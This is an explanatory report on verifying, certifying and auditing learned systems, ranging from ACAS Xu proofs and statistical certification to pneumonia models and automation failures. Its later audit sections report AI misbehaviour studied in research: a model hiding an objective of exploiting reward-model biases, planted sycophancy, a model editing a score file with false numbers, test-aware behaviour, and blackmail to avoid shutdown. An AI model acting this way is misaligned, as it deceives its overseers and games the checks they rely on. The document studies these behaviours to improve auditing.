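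The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Given the position, direction and speed of another aircraft, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its developers modelled how aircraft move and assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer worked out the best advice for a very large number of situations. The resulting table needs more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the computers on an aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes.

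The same advice exists as a table and as a set of networks, so the two can be compared unusually directly. A procedure calculated the table too, so neither version is a list of hand-written rules. But an engineer can look up any entry in the table and correct it without affecting the rest, whereas each piece of advice from a network with 300 hidden units depends on thousands of parameters. The table can also serve as a precise requirement for the networks, because engineers can compare the two at every entry, although this comparison does not cover situations that fall between entries.

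In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that can check those situations as well. One of the ten properties they wrote down is that the network must not report that there is no conflict if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program proved that this holds for all 42 networks to which the property applied. For another property, it found a situation in which a network gave the wrong advice. Some checks ran out of time.

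One required property, about distant, slow aircraft, failed in 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The property had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. Checking a network by proof therefore has the same weakness as DO-178C, since the value of the result depends on how well people wrote the requirement.

### Why larger networks are harder

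The cost of a proof can double with every hidden unit. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x)

The output is h₁ + h₂, and a verifier has to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a quick estimate that treats them separately gives a maximum output of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then has to split the problem into two cases. If x is larger than y, the second unit is at zero and the output is at most 1. If y is larger, the first unit is at zero and the output is also at most 1. This proves the property, but takes two calculations instead of one. With 300 units there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

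*Reluplex* avoided most of this by splitting a unit only when it could not reach an answer without doing so, though some of its proofs still took more than a day. Levy and Perl write that the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and that formal proofs are infeasible for networks with more than a few thousand units.

That limit is too strict for some newer tools. Programs such as α,β-CROWN calculate bounds for all units at once on graphics processors, and split only the units for which the bounds are too loose. In the yearly competition for network verifiers, tools of this type have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters. The property they prove is usually a narrow one:

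class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

In words, no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter the label of the picture x. This rules out the tiny adversarial changes described earlier, but only for that picture, and it doesn't show that the original label was right. The National Academies describe the kinds of change these methods cover as highly restrictive and say the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The leading language models, with many billions of parameters, are far too large for them.

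Faster verification tools would solve only part of the problem. Each input of an ACAS Xu network is a quantity such as a distance or a speed, so an engineer can state a requirement as a range of values. Nobody can specify in pixel values what counts as a pedestrian, so even a verifier that could handle any network would have no such requirement to check.

### What regulators and standards bodies propose

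The National Academies, which advise the US government but do not regulate, conclude that a perception system built by machine learning will never be perfect, and that engineers must design the rest of the machine to allow for its errors. Because proof isn't available for such systems, they recommend that developers test how well the data cover the operating domain, how often the system errs, and whether it has learned shortcuts. They also point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products under which a developer writes a safety case, an argument that supports every safety claim with evidence.

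EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed a procedure called learning assurance, which shifts much of the checking from the finished code to how developers built the network. Developers define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, keep the test data separate from the training data, and then check the trained model's accuracy and stability. EASA set out the details in a series of concept papers and proposed Issue 03 in 2026. Its notice NPA 2025-07, which opens a consultation and isn't binding, proposes official guidance on showing that AI in aviation is trustworthy.

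ED-324, which Europe's EUROCAE and the US body SAE are writing together, would be the counterpart to DO-178C (SAE calls it ARP6983). According to Zietsman, it replaces a complete set of requirements with a complete description of the operating domain. Developers would trace the model and its data to their origins instead of tracing code to requirements, and bounds on statistical performance would replace the expectation of identical behaviour every time. The standard was still in development when Zietsman wrote in June 2026, and its target date had slipped from that month to December.

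If a vision system fails in snow, records of where its training data came from can show how many snowy pictures it was trained on. An assessor could have asked about that before the system was put into use. The records can't show which parameters are at fault, or prove that more snowy pictures would have prevented the failure.

Zietsman also complains that no aviation standard states what the written instructions given to an AI agent must contain, although they are ordinary text that an assessor could check before use. Zietsman would like them to define success, set limits on the agent, explain how people will verify its work and state when the instructions expire. The paper promotes its author's own checklist, but these demands are sensible and easy to meet. However, meeting them doesn't ensure that an agent obeys its instructions, as the Replit case showed.

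Language models raise problems that even the new aviation standard may not solve. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that a traditional safety case assumes a fixed design with known hazards. People discover many of a language model's abilities only after training. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also be unable to stop that model from changing after approval. Where there are no agreed right answers, developers often argue that the new system is no worse than the old one, which may never have passed a formal check.

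### Whether statistics can fill the gap

Levy and Perl believe that statistical certification can do for networks what DO-178C does for written code. An authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and a range of variations in the input, ε. For a camera, the variations might be glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. A program called RoMA then creates many random variations, within ε, of a picture that the network classifies correctly. For each variation, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either as recorded or after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures.

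The scheme needs no access to the parameters, so an outside body can repeat it after every update and may refute the developer's claim. It also requires the authority to state openly how much risk it accepts. On the ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

An error of one percentage point is too large for the targets Levy and Perl have in mind. Their example is an emergency braking system with a δ of one in a billion per hour, which is ten million times smaller. On a normal curve, one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean. A thousand variations will rarely include one more than four standard deviations from the mean, so the data can confirm the curve's shape only near the middle and not at the far end, which determines the answer.

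To limit the error of the average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin t and a confidence of 99 percent, this requires

n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²)

samples. Levy and Perl praise the formula because it lets a developer calculate n in advance, but they don't give the result. For a margin of one in a billion it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The simpler bound for trials without any failure needs only about 4.6 billion samples at the same confidence, which a large computer could manage. But δ in the example applies to an hour of driving, in which a camera takes tens of thousands of pictures, and the samples would have to be as varied as real traffic.

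The certificate also doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses from the outset, because gRoMA starts from pictures that the network classifies correctly. The Uber test car never labelled the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, so testing variations on well-recognised pedestrians would not have revealed that weakness. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the certified range. They describe the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

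For language models, the formal guarantee does not always hold. It requires scores that follow a normal distribution, and when researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often failed the test for one. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44 percent where the true figure was 94.61. Levy and Perl also cite a finding that minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5 to 20 percent of cases. They use it to argue against relying on benchmarks, but a certificate that left out such formatting changes would miss the same problem.

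Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, hold that no statistical test can establish the low failure rates that aviation demands for any software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest level, yet acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

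Butler and Finelli's position is largely compatible with Levy and Perl's because the two concern different failure rates. To show fewer than one failure in 10,000 decisions, a developer needs about 30,000 representative trials without a failure, which is realistic for many learned systems. Butler and Finelli consider experiments informative for failure rates down to about one in ten million hours, and reject them only for lower rates. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, their calculations show that Levy and Perl's proposal fails unless other evidence supports the test results.

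Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether a program always has to meet an ultra-high reliability target. A designer can sometimes avoid that target by adding a runtime monitor, a simple hand-written component that overrides the network near a limit. The certification authority could then accept statistical evidence for the network and apply DO-178C in full to the monitor, which is small enough to trace line by line.

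## Auditing what a system has learned

An audit is an outside check of a system's decisions as a whole. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a customer or a hired firm, looks for faults that no single decision reveals, such as unfair treatment of a group. Khlaaf argues that an audit needs a defined operating domain. Most assessments of algorithms check general properties without defining one, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks that way. For example, an auditor can check whether a language model states the right dose for every drug on one hospital's list, but not whether it is "safe" in general.

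### Four steps, and which of them survive

Suppose a lender decides applications with forty written rules. The auditor starts by reading them and finds one that refuses anyone who has moved house twice in a year. The auditor can tell without running a test that this rule will affect students and seasonal workers. Comparing the March and June versions shows that somebody raised the minimum monthly income from €1,500 to €1,800 and changed nothing else. The auditor then runs logged applications through the program again. If a result differs from the recorded decision, the lender was using different code or a person intervened. Finally, the auditor changes one input at a time, such as the applicant's age, and looks up the rule responsible whenever the decision changes.

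All of these steps require access to the rules and logs, which the Post Office withheld in the Horizon cases. With a learned system, some of the steps fail even when the developer hands over everything.

| Step | Does it work for a learned system? |
|---|---|
| Read the rules | Only if the model is small or built to be readable |
| Compare versions | Only by comparing decisions, because retraining changes almost every parameter |
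| Replay logged cases | Yes, if the developer has kept the old model and its settings, though agents need many runs |
| Change one input | Yes, but the result applies to that case and no rule extends it to others |

Losing the first step, reading, matters most because reading can reveal a problem the auditor wasn't looking for, whereas the other steps mostly answer questions somebody has thought to ask.

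### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Another method produced readable if-then rules from the data. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying.

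Pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than the other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

In an invented example, 20 percent of asthma patients would die if treated at home, 6 percent die in intensive care, and 11 percent of other patients die. The records contain only the 6 and 11 percent death rates. A model fitted to them correctly predicts asthma patients' death rate as long as doctors keep treating them as before. But if a hospital uses the prediction to decide whom to admit, it will send asthma patients home without the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and the rate will rise towards 20 percent.

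Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) says a model with this pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, although a network contains no readable rule that would confirm it. They knew ways to correct the pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could find and make positive.

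An auditor could have found the asthma problem in a network without examining its internal workings. The data that Caruana and colleagues analysed had 46 inputs per patient, and it takes little time to switch asthma on and off in thousands of patient records, compare the predictions, and repeat this for each other input. The case is therefore weaker evidence against networks than it first appears. But a harmful pattern may involve several inputs at once, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Somebody with medical knowledge also has to recognise which results are wrong.

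For their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age, which the training procedure fits and a doctor can view as a graph. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs, shown as coloured maps. With 46 curves and ten maps, there are 56 pictures to check.

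The model again learned that asthma lowers the risk. If a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, the predicted risk is about 10 percent, and an asthma term of −0.3 lowers it to 7.6 percent. If a doctor changes the asthma term to +0.3, the predicted risk becomes 13 percent, and no other term changes. The new value has to come from medical knowledge, because the records don't show what happens to untreated asthma patients. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on those records, since they contain the pattern the doctor removed, so an auditor who compared the two versions by test accuracy alone would choose the dangerous one.

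Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests (averages of many decision trees), although the comparison did not include a neural network. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients get earlier and more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the belief that the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed them at the time because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them.

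Even a readable model of this kind can be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built one that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, and they discussed only the six largest for each of three patients. An auditor reading a model that large is also working from samples.

### Why learned patterns are hard to find

Removing an input does not necessarily remove its influence. If the researchers had deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, the records would still have included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the new model could have used to recognise many of the same patients. An input that stands in for another is called a proxy.

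Lenders and employers often leave out attributes such as sex or ethnicity to prevent discrimination, but several weak proxies can together replace a missing column. Suppose two groups are equally large, and six facts about a person are each twice as common in group A as in group B. If the facts are independent within each group, someone with all six belongs to group A with odds of

2⁶ : 1 = 64 : 1

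or a probability of about 98 percent. None of the six would look suspicious by itself. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program trained mostly on men's CVs. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made it neutral to such terms but had no guarantee that it would not find other ways to discriminate. An auditor can detect the effect by comparing results for the two groups, but only with data on who belongs to which, and a lender that has deleted the attribute may no longer have that.

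Written rules can contain proxies too, as the rule about moving house shows, but an auditor can search a program's text for the word "address". In a network, the influence of an address may be spread over thousands of parameters that also serve other purposes.

Rare behaviour can escape an audit that relies on samples. If a system misbehaves on one input in 100,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in n randomly chosen inputs is

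1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If a system misbehaves on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 inputs has a 1 percent chance of encountering the misbehaviour, and one who tests 10,000 has a 9.5 percent chance. By the 3/n rule, a 95 percent chance requires about 300,000 inputs, and the auditor must also recognise the misbehaviour on seeing it. A service with ten million requests a day would produce about 100 cases daily. The auditor's chances are even lower if the trigger is something ordinary users never type, like the phrase that switched on misaligned answers in the experiments on flawed code. In a written program, the auditor can find such a trigger by reading the code, however rarely it applies.

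The system may also change after the audit, for example when a cloud provider updates the model behind it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, therefore recommend running a fixed set of tests continuously instead of once before release. The paper, from a consultancy, gives no measurements of how often updates change a product's behaviour, but the advice is sound. An audit report should at least name the exact version it covers.

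### What auditors need to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets them inspect and change the model's internal numbers. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Because developers worry that outsiders could leak valuable parameters, the paper proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

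One way to measure how much access helps is to give a model a hidden objective and ask people to find it. Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers taught a model that the reward models used in its training (programs that score answers) had certain biases, and trained it to exploit them. One supposed bias favoured recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model also hid its objective of exploiting these biases from users. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing what the researchers had done.

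| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Parameters and training data | All found the objective |
| One | Questions and answers only | Did not find it |

This supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are a small sample. The training data also included documents describing the supposed biases, so a team could find an explicit explanation by searching the data. Ordinary training data seldom includes such clear explanations of a model's faults.

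Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using two different methods, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

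| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6 |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9 |
| Changing internal numbers to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

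A second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the three best tools. These tools gave no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts, and the agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

White-box tools generally did worse than the best black-box ones, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. But the black-box tools included writing the model's opening words and making it continue the user's side of the conversation, which most chat products don't allow. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it made a model with this behaviour write user messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the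 agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and been trained more strongly not to confess. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group future commercial models will resemble, and warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise during normal training.

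A stronger agent with more time might have a higher success rate, but a real audit would be harder because the auditor wouldn't know that there was exactly one planted behaviour and couldn't report ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

### Words the model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a quicker way for auditors with white-box access to examine a model's internals. Circuit tracing reconstructs the steps behind one answer, whereas the lens lists the words a model is inclined to use at a given moment, even if it never writes them.

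A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the corresponding numbers in the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model already has a table, W, that turns the numbers in its last layer into a score for every token. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens applies the same table to an earlier layer:

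scores = W · J · h

The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to use a word from the effects of any one sentence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a theory in neuroscience, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. The paper finds that the patterns picked out by the lens play a similar part in the model's reasoning, but doesn't claim that the model has experiences. In one test, researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the lens shows something the model uses to work out its answers.

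The researchers also applied the lens to the model from Anthropic's 2025 exercise. On ordinary requests, including "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the answer. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and an older version of the method found neither in the original model. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

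This is promising, but the researchers already knew about the hidden objective when they counted "reward" and "bias". An auditor without that knowledge would see the two words in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "prompt" and have to guess that they mattered. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into one token, and the patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Gurnee and colleagues say that a well-practised bad habit might bypass these patterns, so a model could have one even if nothing suspicious appears in the list.

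In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the discovery an important step towards understanding language models. The contributors include two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Anthropic invited the commentary, but one contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently repeated some of the experiments on an open-weight model.

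### Models that recognise a test

An audit assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. This assumption may not hold for language models that can recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, models classified transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

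A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the behaviour. The improvement may therefore be smaller in real use.

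Gurnee and colleagues examined the effect in a model's internal workings. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's e-mail and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic notes that earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in this situation. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The lens had shown "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. The researchers then removed the internal patterns for these and similar words and ran the scenario another 180 times.

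| | Reasoning mentions a test | Attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71 percent | 0 of 180 runs |
| Patterns removed | 3 percent | 13 of 180 runs |

Even without these patterns, the model refused in 93 percent of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The removed words also included general ones such as "experiment" and "scenario", so some of the change may come from damage to other reasoning. The scenario is also contrived, and the 71 percent figure is weak evidence of how often models notice more ordinary tests. Still, an auditor who had seen only the first 180 runs would have concluded, by the 3/n rule, that the blackmail rate was probably below 1.7 percent, compared with the 7 percent found when the patterns were removed.

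Rule-based automation behaves differently under test only if somebody writes a rule that makes it do so. The two-threshold thermostat can't behave better in a laboratory, because nothing in its rule depends on where it is. Volkswagen's engineers, however, programmed the software in its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully only during the test, and on the road the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

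Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' exhaust on the road. Once investigators knew what to look for, they could find the conditions in the software and ask who had put them there. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, probably because its training data contain many descriptions of tests. An auditor can still compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, much as the researchers did with the cars. To find out whether recognising the test caused a difference, the auditor would need an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, which black-box access does not allow.

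## Catching failures in operation: human supervisors and written safeguards

Some faults get past every test and audit, so operators also need a way to catch them while a system is running. They can have a person watch the system, or add a simple written program that overrides it near a limit. Engineers used both methods long before machine learning became common, and the weaknesses of human supervision were well known by the 1980s.

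### What automation leaves for people

Companies often automate a process because people are slow and make mistakes, then employ a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people do this job badly, with examples from process plants and cockpits.

Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator can adjust a process by hand with only a few smooth changes, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, but has to take over when something is wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act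 on very little information.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, because the computer makes them faster than a person could and uses more factors. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person who must judge its decisions "has been given an impossible task".

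Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. If ice slowly builds up on an aircraft's wings while the autopilot is holding the altitude, the autopilot gradually raises the nose to make up for the lost lift. The altitude looks normal until the autopilot can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

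Bainbridge was writing about rule-based automation, but a medical study suggests that learned systems can also erode skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop.

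### Pilots and autopilot modes

An autopilot responds to the same command differently in different modes. In what researchers call mode confusion, pilots mistake which mode is active and so misjudge what the aircraft will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this in the 1990s by testing experienced airline pilots in a simulator. Many of the pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the automation, and these gaps mattered most in unusual situations with little time to think.

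An Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep. The two settings looked much alike on the display.

Air France Flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 after its flight controls changed mode. The Airbus A330 had been cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). BEA's *Final Report* (2012) describes how ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law,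 the computers prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift. Alternate law does not include this protection.

One of the copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The software then made the situation more confusing, because a written rule treated the data behind the warning as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speed rose. The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. Within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft had fallen into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

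One of the copilots read the change to alternate law aloud from a display, but nobody knows how well they understood it. Their training met the regulatory standards of the time but had not prepared them to fly by hand at that altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

Instructors could identify exactly what that training lacked, because every mode and control law has a name, a written definition and an indication on a display. The manufacturer can give instructors a complete list of modes to teach. A system with six modes has at most 30 possible changes between them, so a course can cover them all. After the accident, the BEA recommended that pilots practise manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude. Such training doesn't guarantee that a frightened pilot will recognise the mode.

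### What people expect from a learned system

No comparable list exists for a large network. Its supervisors have to work out its strengths and weaknesses from the answers they have seen. If they guess wrongly, a better model can give worse results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express this as

performance in use = Σₓ h(x) · t(x)

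Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x) is the share of a user's questions that are x. An ordinary benchmark fixes h in advance, but in practice h depends on what users believe the model can do.

In an example based on theirs, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give model A only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After watching model B solve a hard calculus problem, the user gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, and it gets a third wrong. Model B therefore makes more mistakes in use, even though it can answer everything that model A can.

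To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had got another question right, and could then change their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change, so the team used a learned model to find pairs that would, and collected 18,972 responses. People's generalisations followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model trained on the responses, predicted whether someone would change an estimate with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 when the prediction used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also showed that a wrong answer was more likely to change people's minds than a right one.

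The team then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight models. If b is the expected chance of success and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each case scores

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers, which suits users who need to be very sure before relying on the model. The team divided the total by the highest possible score, so a result of 1 means perfect expectations.

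| Model | User needs to be 50 percent sure | User needs to be 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when mistakes counted for little and the worst when they counted heavily, but in the second case the models differed only slightly. With such a large α, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people would have given the model just over a 60 percent chance of success on those questions, and the figure is almost the same for the weakest models. People's expectations were poor for all eight. These expectations also came from BERT's predictions, not directly from people, and were based on a single observed answer. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people have had more practice with chatbots since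 then.

### Updates that break what people have learned

People who use the same system every day learn more about it than survey participants can from one answer, but an update may make some of that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. A new version is right 98 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, but its remaining errors concern elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know this.

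Researchers tested the effect with an online game in which workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object and was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting every recommendation earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

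Halfway through, some workers received a version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. Their earnings rose if it made no new kinds of error, but if it made new ones, they earned less than workers who had kept the old version. For example, a worker who avoids all the old version's errors accepts 80 percent of its recommendations and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the new version's errors fall on objects for which this worker has learned to trust Marvin. The worker's average then drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents until they notice the new pattern.

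To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. For one method of predicting deaths in hospital, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40. Developers can reduce this incompatibility by adding a penalty to the training loss for every error that the old model didn't make. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

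The designers of the game made the correct answers random so that workers could judge Marvin only by its record. A doctor can also use medical knowledge to spot a bad recommendation, but that doesn't always help. In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to assess its output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

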